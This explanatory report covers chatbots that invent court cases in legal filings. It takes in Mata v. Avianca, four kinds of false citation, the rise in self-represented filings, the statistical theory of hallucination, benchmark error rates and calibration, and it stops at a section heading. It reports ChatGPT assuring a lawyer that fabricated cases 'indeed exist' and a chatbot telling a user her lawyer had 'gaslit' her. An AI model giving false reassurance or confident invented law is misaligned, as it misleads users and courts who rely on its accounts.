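# Confident legal advice from AI built on invented court cases: who is harmed and who answers for it

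## Precedent, citations and the people who ask a chatbot for legal help

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT will answer a legal question or draft a court paper for anyone who asks. Some of the court decisions they cite do not exist. People usually call these hallucinations, meaning false statements that a language model (the text-generating program behind a chatbot) presents as fact.

An invented decision matters because courts in the United States, England and other common-law countries rely on precedent, meaning earlier decisions that later courts follow or must consider. A decision binds the courts below the one that made it. Other courts may find it persuasive but can disagree. Anyone arguing a point of law therefore has to cite decisions that support it, precisely enough for the judge and the other side to find them.

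### The parts of a citation

American lawyers cite court decisions in a fixed format. For example, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, 448 (S.D.N.Y. 2023) refers to one page of the 2023 ruling that made invented cases notorious.

| Part | In the example | What it tells the reader | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case name | Mata v. Avianca, Inc. | Who sued whom | Compare it with the heading of the decision, or with the court's own register of cases (the docket) |
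| Volume | 678 | Which book in the series | Look up volume, reporter and page together in a legal database |
| Reporter | F. Supp. 3d | The series: the Federal Supplement, third series, which prints decisions of federal trial courts | As above |
| First page | 443 | Where the decision starts | As above |
| Page reference | 448 | Where the passage relied on stands | Turn to that page; online copies mark the page breaks |
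| Court and year | S.D.N.Y. 2023 | The federal trial court for the Southern District of New York, and the year of the ruling | Read the heading of the decision |

Users can look up a decision by its volume, reporter and page in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big commercial databases, or on several free websites. The lookup takes about a minute and shows whether the decision exists and whether the case name matches the citation. Somebody still has to read the decision to find out whether it supports the argument.

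### What a signature on a filing means

In American federal courts, the person who signs a filing is responsible for its citations. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires every filing to be signed by a lawyer, or by the party if they don't have one. By filing the paper, the signer certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. This duty is the same wherever the signer found the citations. A judge who finds a breach may impose a sanction, such as a fine, but it must be no more severe than deterrence requires.

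Federal judges expect people who represent themselves in court ("pro se" litigants in American usage) to check the authorities they cite, even though judges read their papers charitably and often forgive technical defects. In *Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue*, a ruling of 30 September 2026 described by the National Law Review, Judge Nina Wang held that a serviceman suing over tax collection without a lawyer still had to make sure that his cases supported the points he cited them for. She ordered him to explain why she should not sanction him under Rule 11.

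In England and Wales, Part 22 of the Civil Procedure Rules is similar to Rule 11. A party or their lawyer signs a statement of truth on a claim or defence, and anyone who signs without an honest belief in it risks contempt of court proceedings. The statement covers facts, not case law, so it applies less directly to false citations than Rule 11 does.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late, since the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to reply that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit. He had practised only in state courts and did not know this area of federal law, so he asked ChatGPT, then about three months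 old, for decisions that supported the point. It produced them, with names and citations. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting brief on 1 March 2023 without looking at any of the cases.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cited cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel writes in *Mata v. Avianca* that he searched too, without success, and ordered the lawyers who had cited them to hand over copies. Schwartz testified that he had looked for the full text of one decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and had not found it. He assumed it was unpublished or hard to access, and "just never thought it could be made up". He also asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. According to Wikipedia's article *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, it replied that they did "indeed exist" and could be found in well-known databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis.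 This check was worthless because it relied on the same program that had made up the citations.

On 25 April the lawyers filed what they presented as excerpts of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The text of *Varghese* starts as a widow's claim over a death, turns into a man's complaint that an overbooked airline left him behind, and breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". On 22 June 2023 he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He based the fine partly on the lawyers' conduct after they cited the false cases, which he found to be in bad faith. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth in March or April.

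Castel had attached *Varghese* to his ruling as a warning, and both Westlaw and LexisNexis at first loaded its text into their databases, with working links from its citations to other invented cases. The publishers removed the text within days, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). This happened in the first months of public chatbots. The technology has changed a good deal since, but the false citations have continued. Damien Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 court decisions by 17 May 2026.

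### Four kinds of false citation

When Judge Castel examined *Varghese*, a fabricated court decision cited as real, he found most of the errors that courts have since found in other fabricated cases. Its citation, 925 F.3d 1339, points to a page within *J.D. v. Azar*, another court's ruling that begins on page 1291 of the same volume. Its docket number belongs to a suit by George Cornea. The clerk of the appeals court that supposedly decided it found no party named Varghese in any case since the court began electronic filing in 2010.

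The text cited "Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp." at 738 F.2d 1153, but the decision printed on that page is *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, so the citation was real and the name was wrong. The text also cited *In re Rimstat*, a genuine ruling about penalties for lawyers' misconduct, as authority on bankruptcy. This is a misrepresented case, meaning a real decision cited for something it does not say. In *Miller*, the Colorado suit, one cited decision had the opposite outcome from the one the filing claimed. The remaining kind of error is the false quotation, which attributes words to a real decision that does not contain them. A federal appeals court dealt with one in *D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms* in 2026.

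These kinds of error overlap, and UNC Law Library notes that nobody has yet settled on a classification, though LexisNexis is introducing warning labels for much the same four categories. The errors differ in how much work it takes to catch them. Looking up the citation exposes a fabricated case, but a reader who checks only that the citation numbers lead to a case will miss a wrong name. Catching a false quotation requires searching the decision's text. Catching a misrepresented case can require reading the decision with some understanding of it, the step that a person without legal training is least able to take.

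### Who asks a chatbot for legal help

The offenders in *Mata* were lawyers with some thirty years' practice, a law firm and a research budget. People without lawyers had already run into the same trouble. On 8 May 2023, weeks before Castel ruled, the Court of Appeal of Western Australia dismissed an appeal by a Mr Nash, who was representing himself, and found that authorities he cited were fictitious. The judges suspected that he had used ChatGPT or a similar tool.

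Money is the usual reason for going without a lawyer, but not the only one. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, observes that people never pursue most of their legal claims because the barriers are too high. Nan Zhong, an engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and organisations about suing universities that had rejected his son, but none would take the case. Some did not want to fight institutions with far greater resources, and others feared threats. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* (2026) reports that he and his son then drafted the complaints with AI and have since won several procedural rulings, including one that partly defeated a motion to dismiss. Graciela Dela Torre had a lawyer, who told her that she could not reopen a disability claim she had settled. According to the insurer Nippon Life, whose account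 Kalish (2026) summarises in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, she asked ChatGPT whether he had "gaslit" her, was told that he had, and dismissed her lawyers.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, put the choice into a small model. (All three work for an AI company.) A person with a claim worth *v* compares three payoffs:

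- with a lawyer: π_L·v − p, where π_L is the chance of winning and p the lawyer's price;
- alone: π_S·v − (1 − a)·d, where π_S is a lower chance of winning, d the cost in effort of drafting the papers, and a the share of that effort which AI removes;
- dropping the matter: zero.

In a hypothetical example, a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person alone wins 20% of the time and puts in drafting effort worth $4,000. Nobody then chooses to go alone, because claims below about $16,700 are not worth bringing and larger ones go to a lawyer. If AI removes three quarters of the drafting effort, going alone becomes the best choice for every claim between $5,000 and $22,500. People would otherwise have dropped the claims below about $16,700, which make up most of that range, and taken the rest to a lawyer. The model holds the chances of winning fixed, so it does not account for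 AI drafts that contain fabricated cases.

Federal court filings have moved in the direction the model predicts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that self-represented people accounted for about 11% of civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, for roughly two decades, and for 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. Law360 Pulse gives their counts as an average of about 23,000 suits a year from 2005 to 2022, and 41,490 in 2025. The rise is largest in cases where the main work is writing out what happened, such as civil rights and consumer credit cases, and close to zero in patent and securities suits. These figures exclude state and local courts, which handle over 90% of American civil litigation and where more people go without a lawyer.

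It is harder to say whether AI caused the rise. Zhang and colleagues used prisoners' petitions from the same districts as a comparison group and still found a relative increase of 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after allowing for the earlier trend. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts objected in an interview with Law360 Pulse that consumer debt and defaults have been rising too, and that self-represented filings grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, before chatbots could have been the cause. That earlier growth was far slower, and the timing and mix of cases both suggest that AI contributed to the recent rise. But no study has shown that a given suit would not have been filed without it.

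The figure in circulation for how many self-represented people use a chatbot is wrong. Kalish writes that two recent studies found AI-flagged writing in over 18% of self-represented people's filings, but neither study found that. Shah and Levy ran 200 federal complaints from each year through a commercial AI detector. It flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The flagged share was still only 1.0% for 2023, but it rose to 3.5% the next year, 10.5% the year after that and 18.0% by early 2026. Those are shares of all complaints in the sample, including lawyers' work, and the archive they drew on holds too few papers by self-represented people. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, which attacks Shah and Levy's paper for trusting AI detectors at all, also wrongly attributes the filings to self-represented people.

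In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied only self-represented plaintiffs, using 12,842 complaints from two broad categories of federal case. He scored each complaint for three traits common in AI prose: sentences of even length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. He then measured how many more complaints scored high after ChatGPT's release than before it. The increase was 13.9% of freely drafted complaints and 4.3% of those on court forms, or 9.8% of the two combined. Because this method measures style, it misses anyone who asked a chatbot for cases but wrote the complaint in their own words. The true share of users is therefore probably higher, but nobody has surveyed the litigants to find out.

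Among the freely drafted complaints, the flagged ones also had more legal citations, with a median of 6.0 per thousand words compared with 4.4 in the rest. Neither study checked whether the cited decisions exist. The users do not appear to be mainly poor. Cohen-Sasson found no significant difference in fee waivers between flagged and unflagged complaints, and the share of all self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

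A language model invents a case, the confident tone of the answer leads someone to believe it, and a court penalises the person who signed the filing. The company that trains and offers the model receives at most a bad rating or a lower test score, and it is unsettled whether anyone but the signer can be held responsible for the harm.

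## How a language model produces a case that does not exist, and how often

A chatbot does not look cases up unless its developer has connected it to a database or web search. Without one, it writes from the statistical patterns in its training text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability based on the request and the text so far. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

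### From the request to the citation

In *Mata*, the lawyer wanted decisions holding that a bankruptcy pauses the two-year limit for suing an airline. Nobody recorded the probabilities inside ChatGPT as it answered him, but the steps that led to *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* would have been roughly these:

1. Lawyers usually back a statement of law with a case, so a case name is likely to come early in the answer.
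2. The request concerns a passenger and an airline. A surname, "v." and the name of an airline fit it well.
3. A volume number, a reporter and a page number normally follow a case name. For a federal appeal of recent decades, the third series of the Federal Reporter ("F.3d") is a likely choice.
4. The court and the year come next, and they tend to match the reporter because they match it in real citations.
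5. A sentence follows on what the court decided. The request has already supplied its content.

The program never compares the result with a list of real decisions. The volume and year in the false citation even matched, because ChatGPT dated *Varghese* to 2019 and volume 925 of the series does print decisions from that year.

The model gets the form right because every citation in its training text repeats it, but the particular numbers follow no such pattern. A model can't work out from the parties' names that *Mata* starts on page 443 of volume 678. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast between spelling, which has regularities a model can learn, and birthdays, which have none. Kalai and his colleagues, three of the four of whom work at OpenAI, asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, without web search. ChatGPT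 gave a title from Carnegie Mellon in 2002, DeepSeek one from Harvard in 2005 and Llama one from MIT in 2007. All three looked like computer science dissertations, but every title and year was wrong.

The program picks each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token, but its answers can still be false. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues ran most of the tests in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) at zero, and the four models they tested, all from 2023, still answered most of the questions wrongly.

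Kalai and colleagues argue that writing one token at a time is not the root cause either. Any set of probabilities over whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for each next token, given the ones before it, so a program that composed whole answers at once with the same probabilities would produce the same false cases. Writing token by token may still matter in practice, because once the text reads "as the court held in *Varghese v.*", no true ending is left, and the training text has few examples of lawyers stopping mid-citation to admit that they have no such case.

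A request for supporting cases also presupposes that some exist. Dahl and colleagues tested how models handle false premises by asking about dissenting opinions that the named judge had never written. For Supreme Court cases, GPT-4 accepted the premise 69% of the time, GPT-3.5 34% and Google's PaLM 2 99%. They also asked in which year the Supreme Court had overruled decisions that it has never overruled. GPT-4 named a year in 53% of answers, GPT-3.5 in 82% and PaLM 2 in 100%. Meta's Llama 2 almost never accepted either premise, but it often answered that the case or the judge did not exist when both were real, so its result does not show better knowledge.

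### Why true training text still leads to false statements

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they produce a base model by fitting a model to an enormous body of text, so that its probabilities match the text as closely as possible. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a good base model states certain kinds of falsehood at a minimum rate, even if every sentence in its training text is true.

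For example, a training text might mention court decisions ten times: case A five times, case B three times, and cases C and D once each. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next mention, in new text from the same source, will be of a case that has not yet appeared. The estimate is the share of mentions that are of cases seen exactly once, here two out of ten, or 20%.

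To predict such text well, a model has to keep about 20% of its probability for cases that were not in its training data. It cannot distinguish the names and numbers of real cases it wasn't trained on from made-up ones, so it spreads the 20% over everything that looks like a citation, nearly all of which is false. When the model generates text, about one in five of the cases it cites will therefore be invented.

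Kalai and Vempala put this as an inequality. For a training set of *n* documents, with a probability of at least 99%:

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Calibration is the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. A model that generates text is calibrated if the statements it gives a certain probability appear in real text about that often. The last two terms are close to zero if the training set is large and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.

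Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They start from the idea that producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Let V be the set of true statements and E the set of plausible false ones. Someone draws up a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are picked at random from E. The model serves as the judge: a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E. Then:

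error rate ≥ 2 × share of the test judged wrongly − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all passing statements together and their share of the training text. The proof takes only a few steps:

- If a false statement passes, the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. So the share of E that passes is no larger than the probability that the model itself will produce one of those falsehoods.
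- If the model is calibrated, the share of true statements that fail is about equal to the total probability of everything that fails. Failing true statements account for at most |V|/|E| of this total. The remainder is the probability that the model will produce one of the failing falsehoods.
- Every falsehood either passes or fails, so the two probabilities add up to the model's error rate. The two shares add up to twice the share of the test judged wrongly, because each makes up half of the test.

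If a model cannot distinguish real citations from invented ones at all, it gets half of the test wrong, and nearly all the citations it writes itself are wrong.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound. Let *N* be the number of training statements, *s* the share of them whose subject appears only once, and |E| now the number of wrong answers to a question. With a probability of at least 99%:

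error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements, each giving the volume and page of a court decision, and 20 million of them concern obscure decisions that appear nowhere else in the text. Suppose also that each decision has one correct combination of volume and page and a million plausible wrong ones. Then *s* is 0.20, the term for wrong answers is 0.000002 and the term for sampling error is about 0.015, so a calibrated base model would give a false citation at least 18.5% of the time. With only one million statements and the same share of obscure decisions, the sampling term grows to about 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum falls to 8.2%, though the true rate need not be lower.

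The errors in this example mainly concern decisions that the training text never mentions. The 20 million that appear once are used to estimate how many such decisions there are. A user who asks only about famous cases would see an error rate far below 18.5%. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated models have error rates close to the lower bound, so the bound could not be much higher.

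### How far the argument applies to court cases

The theorem rests on several assumptions, and legal citations fit some of them better than others:

- **The training text is free of errors.** Real text is not, and errors in it can only be expected to push the rate up. Legal text now contains its own supply: Judge Castel attached the whole of *Varghese* to his ruling.
- **The facts are arbitrary.** Knowing the citations of other cases must not help with this one. That holds for page numbers, but volume numbers rise with the years, so a model can narrow them down.
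- **Each question has one correct answer, and users ask about cases in the same proportions as the training text mentions them.** A person who asks for a decision on an unusual point may be asking for something that no court has ever decided. The only true reply is then that there is none.
- **The model is calibrated.** Base models generally are, because pretraining rewards it. Post-training tends to make calibration worse.

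Neither paper counts how often court decisions occur in training text, so the formulas yield no rate for legal citations. Kalai and Vempala doubted that their bound explains false references to books and articles, since authors and libraries list most publications in several places. They suggested limited capacity as another cause. A model stores what it learns in a finite number of adjustable values, so it may fail to retain even a reference that appears many times in its training text. Leading precedents resemble such references, because later decisions cite them often. Later decisions may rarely cite a routine trial court ruling, and developers remove duplicate documents from the training text. The bound therefore explains errors about obscure rulings better than errors about well-known ones.

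The proof in the 2023 paper does not show that hallucinations of some kind are generally inevitable, although Dahl and colleagues took the paper as support for that view. Kalai and Vempala warn against this reading, and Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that never outputs a falsehood. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem allows such a program because the program replies "I don't know" far more often than people do in the training text. This makes it badly miscalibrated, so δ is large and the theorem's minimum error rate drops to zero or below.

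Post-training could teach a chatbot to admit when it doesn't know, although most tests that developers use give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing. Looking cases up in a database is another way to avoid the problem, because the database can contain decisions that the training text never mentioned. If the search finds nothing, the system can say so, or it can still produce a citation from the patterns in its training text.

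### More errors on less-known law

If missing or rare facts cause the errors, models should do worse on obscure cases than on famous ones. Dahl and colleagues tested this on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the American federal courts and asked the models 14 kinds of question about them, in more than 800,000 queries. On questions with a recorded answer, GPT-4 answered falsely 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

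These figures are rates of false answers to questions about real cases, though people often quote them as rates of fabricated cases. The false answers included naming the wrong judge, court or outcome. The researchers chose their cases at random, so most were obscure, but a chatbot drafting a brief can choose which cases to cite and may choose ones that are common in its training text.

The results mostly follow the expected pattern. When given a case's name and citation and asked which court decided it, GPT-4 made no mistakes on Supreme Court cases, where the citation identifies the court, but was wrong on 49% of appeals court cases and 83% of trial court cases. Part of this increase comes from having more courts to choose from, since there are 13 federal appeals courts and 94 federal trial courts. Comparing Supreme Court cases with one another avoids this problem. Among those cases, the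 error rates of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 fell sharply for the most prominent tenth. They were highest for the oldest and newest decisions and lowest for those from the 1950s and 1960s.

There were exceptions. The models did worst on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which lawyers regard as one of the most influential. When GPT-4 was shown a few worked examples and asked for the citation to a named case, it was wrong for 69% of Supreme Court cases but only 27% of trial court cases. GPT-3.5 was wrong for 64% of Supreme Court cases and 94% of trial court cases. Refusals did not count as errors, so GPT-4's lower error rate on trial court cases may reflect more refusals to answer about obscure cases. But Dahl and colleagues describe refusals as generally rare, which leaves the result partly unexplained.

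The easiest question was whether a case exists. When asked without examples, GPT-3.5 wrongly denied the existence of fewer than 1% of the real cases. This low error rate makes it look more reliable than it was, because the models tended to answer "yes" for any case, including invented ones the researchers tested separately. The same tendency would explain why ChatGPT assured the lawyer in *Mata* that his cases were real.

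A more recent test found a similar gap for statutes. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three freely available models which article of a data protection law covers a given matter. She compared the European Union's GDPR, which has a vast amount written about it online, with the much newer Saudi law. The models could not look anything up, but the instructions allowed them to answer that no such article existed or that they were unsure. They named the right article for 94% to 100% of the direct questions about the GDPR. For the Saudi law, they named the right article for 7% to 40% and a false one for 60% to 77%.

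It made little difference whether Alrajeh asked in Arabic or in English. The most likely explanation is the amount of training text about each law, although she could not measure this because she had no access to the text. The false answers again had the right form. For questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong Saudi citations were within three articles of the correct one. The study is small because daily limits on free use restricted her to 372 of 720 planned responses, only 55 of them from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also concerns articles of statutes, which are fewer than court decisions and easier to number plausibly.

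### How retrieval changes the errors

In retrieval, a search program selects documents that seem relevant to a question and gives their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an open-book exam. A model working alone may give a plausible but wrong year for an obscure decision, whereas a model with retrieval can copy the year from the record.

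A citation copied from a retrieved decision belongs to a real case, so retrieval should make fabricated cases much rarer. The model still has to explain what the decision means for the question, and here it can misrepresent a real case. Several features of law make this likely:

- Many legal questions have no single document that answers them. The answer may depend on decisions from different courts and decades, or no court may have settled the point.
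- Search programs look mainly for similar wording. A decision can match the question closely and still come from the wrong state, or rest on a rule that a later court has abandoned.
- The training text may contain far more about a general rule than about the exception that applies. The model may then follow the general rule even if the retrieved document sets out the exception.
- Judges write for lawyers who already know the background, and leave much of it out.

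Magesh and colleagues tested three legal research products that combined a language model with retrieval and that their publishers then advertised as largely or entirely free of hallucinations. They wrote more than 200 questions, registered their plan in advance and checked the answers by hand. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two and answered 42% of the questions accurately, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, which kept down its number of false answers.

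All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, but they date from 2024, so the results are not a guide to what lawyers can buy today. The results do show what kinds of mistake remain when a model has documents to work from. Lexis+ AI applied the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real decision that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the ruling on same-sex marriage, and added further errors. Retrieval did not eliminate invention, since the Westlaw product quoted a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

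The range of 17% to 33% covers any answer that contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it, a much broader category than fabricated cases.

In principle, developers should find it easier to stop a model from misstating a retrieved document than from inventing a case. Kalai and Vempala point out that there is no clear statistical reason for a model to misstate a document it has been given, since a program can compare the answer with the text and discard what does not match. Checking an answer against a legal decision, though, often requires understanding the argument as well as matching the words.

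### How often drafted court papers cite false cases

Self-represented litigants usually use a general chatbot rather than a product for lawyers, and they often ask it to draft a whole document. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how many false citations such drafts contain. The Princeton University researchers collected real filings that contained hallucinated citations and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. One prompt is a request for an objection, supported by relevant cases, to a judge's recommendation to deny a woman a waiver of court fees. It includes the facts that she has no income of her own and shares a bank account with her husband.

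The researchers gave the same 92 prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had at some point been the default for free users, so the experiment fairly represents what people who couldn't afford a lawyer or a subscription would have used. The drafts contained more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked them all in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions.

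About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Liu and colleagues put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at 0.001. Choosing the best of eight models for the comparison exaggerates the rise somewhat, because the lowest of several measurements is often partly luck. The eight models produced some 8,000 citations, an average of about a thousand each, so 1.23% may represent only a dozen or so false ones, but luck is unlikely to account for a fivefold increase.

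The experiment does not show why the newer model did worse. Newer models cite more cases per document, which gives them more opportunities for error but does not by itself raise the error rate per citation. They also cite less familiar cases. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times in other decisions, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. Obscurity alone does not explain the errors, because GPT-4o did far better than GPT-3.5 despite citing more obscure cases. Improvements in the models evidently outweighed the effect of obscurity for a time.

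Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false if no such case exists, or if the case name does not match the volume and page, as with one of the citations inside *Varghese*. They did not count misrepresented cases, false quotations or references to the wrong page within a real decision, so the full rate of hallucinated citations must be higher than the figures above, by an unknown amount.

The choice of prompts, by contrast, may overstate the rate of false citations for more ordinary questions. All the prompts come from filings that already contained a false citation, so they may concern subjects on which chatbots do unusually badly.

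Access to web search would matter even more, but the description of the experiment does not mention it, so it is unclear whether the later models had it. If they did not, the results show how well the models reproduce citations from training alone, and chatbots that search before answering could have a different rate of false citations. If the models could search, GPT-5.1 produced false citations that it could have checked.

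A low rate of false citations can still mean a high risk that a document contains at least one. The drafts averaged about eleven citations, if the researchers ran every prompt once per model. If each citation in a ten-citation brief has probability *p* of being false, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

| Model | False citations | Average number in a ten-citation brief | Chance of at least one |
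|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (early models) | about 25% | 2.5 | 94% |
| GPT-4o (best version, mid-2024) | 1.23% | 0.12 | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 0.66 | 49% |

If errors were independent, then at GPT-5.1's rate about half of briefs with ten citations would contain at least one false citation, and about three quarters of those with twenty would. But they probably aren't independent. A prompt on a subject with few real decisions may produce several invented cases in the same draft, while a draft on a well-covered subject has none. The average number of false citations per brief would then be the same, but they would be concentrated in fewer briefs.

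The series ends with GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. Liu and colleagues used a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.8, to check citations rather than to draft documents. Alrajeh's test from July 2026 is more recent but covers only statutes. Neither study measures how often 2026 chatbots cite non-existent cases in court papers. Charlotin's database of court decisions cannot provide that rate either, because it lists only false citations that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about, and there is no matching count of AI-drafted papers whose citations were all real.

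## Why the answer sounds certain and why people believe it

A false citation does little harm if the reader doubts it enough to look it up, but chatbots rarely give the reader a reason to doubt it, as the lawyer in *Mata* found.

### Internal probability, stated confidence and tone

People who call a model overconfident may mean any of three things:

- Its internal probability is too high. This is the probability that the model gives to an answer as it generates the text. Chatbot users normally never see it. Researchers can read it off if they have the model itself, or estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree.
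- Its stated confidence is too high. This is the figure or phrase that the model gives when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%" or "very high".
- Its tone is too sure. "The court held" conveys near certainty, while "the court may have held" does not.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten times for a decision on the same point, and it names *Varghese* in three answers and other cases in seven. Its internal confidence in *Varghese* is then about 30%. It might still state 90% if asked for a figure, and the sentence "the court held in *Varghese*" sounds close to certain. Few users ask, so they usually have only the tone to judge by.

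A model's tone only loosely matches its internal confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a score that compares the two, claim by claim. A model scores 1 if its wording always matches its internal confidence and 0.5 if the two are unrelated. The leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. Researchers need a scale to compare words with probabilities, and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes one from psychological studies of how likely people think something is when they hear a given hedge.

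A model that gives the same false answer every time could still mislead the reader even if its tone perfectly matched its internal confidence. Calibration must therefore be measured against the correct answers.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, then compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. The table shows this comparison for an imaginary chatbot that gave 100 citations, each with a confidence figure.

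| Stated confidence | Citations | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 25 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 points |

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error. It averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

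Here it is 0.60 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.20. The chatbot's confidence is always too high, by an average of 20 percentage points.

A low calibration error does not make the confidence figures useful for finding false citations. If the same chatbot gave every citation a confidence of 65%, its error would be zero, because 65 of the 100 are correct. But the figures would not help the reader tell which 35 are false.

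### Calibration on legal questions

Dahl and colleagues used the questions about real American cases to measure calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in their four models from 2023. All four were overconfident, with calibration errors of 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. GPT-4 gave the fewest false answers but was worse calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, so its mistakes were more likely to mislead. Calibration was also worse for questions about the lower courts, where people without lawyers usually bring their cases.

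The closest evidence on newer chatbots comes from Indian contract law. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) removed names, dates and places from the facts of 60 disputes and put them to three chatbots through their consumer apps in early 2026. Ten of the disputes tested a 2018 amendment that made courts much more willing to order a party to carry out a contract. The researchers told each chatbot to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict, the statute behind it and a confidence score from 1 to 10. They counted wrong verdicts with a score of 9 or 10 as high-confidence errors.

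| | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Perplexity (Sonar) | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts out of 60 | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| High-confidence errors | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| High-confidence errors as a share of all 60 cases | 6.7% | 15.0% | 31.7% |
| Mean confidence score | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

The percentages depend on both how often a chatbot was wrong and how sure it was when wrong. Meta AI's 31.7% equals its overall error rate because it rated its confidence at 9 or 10 every time it was wrong. Users therefore could not use its scores to spot its mistakes. ChatGPT had the highest average confidence score of the three, but it got 88% of the verdicts right, so its confidence was much closer to its accuracy.

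John and colleagues caution that the prompt may have pushed the scores up, since it called for a definitive verdict in the voice of a senior judge. Because of that wording, the test also can't show how often the chatbots would have admitted that they didn't know. The difference between ChatGPT's four high-confidence errors and Perplexity's nine could easily be chance, but Meta AI's nineteen are too many for chance to explain. Meta AI ran inside WhatsApp, which did not show which model was answering, so other researchers who repeat the test can't be sure they are using the same system.

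The study counts wrong verdicts rather than fabricated cases, but some of the errors involved invented law. Perplexity, which searches the web before answering, made up a seven-day period for fixing a breach, where the statute requires at least 30 days' written notice. Meta AI gave a score of 10 to a verdict on whether the 2018 amendment covers older contracts. It treated the point as settled and missed that the Supreme Court had recalled its ruling on it in 2024.

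### How training on human preferences removes doubt from the wording

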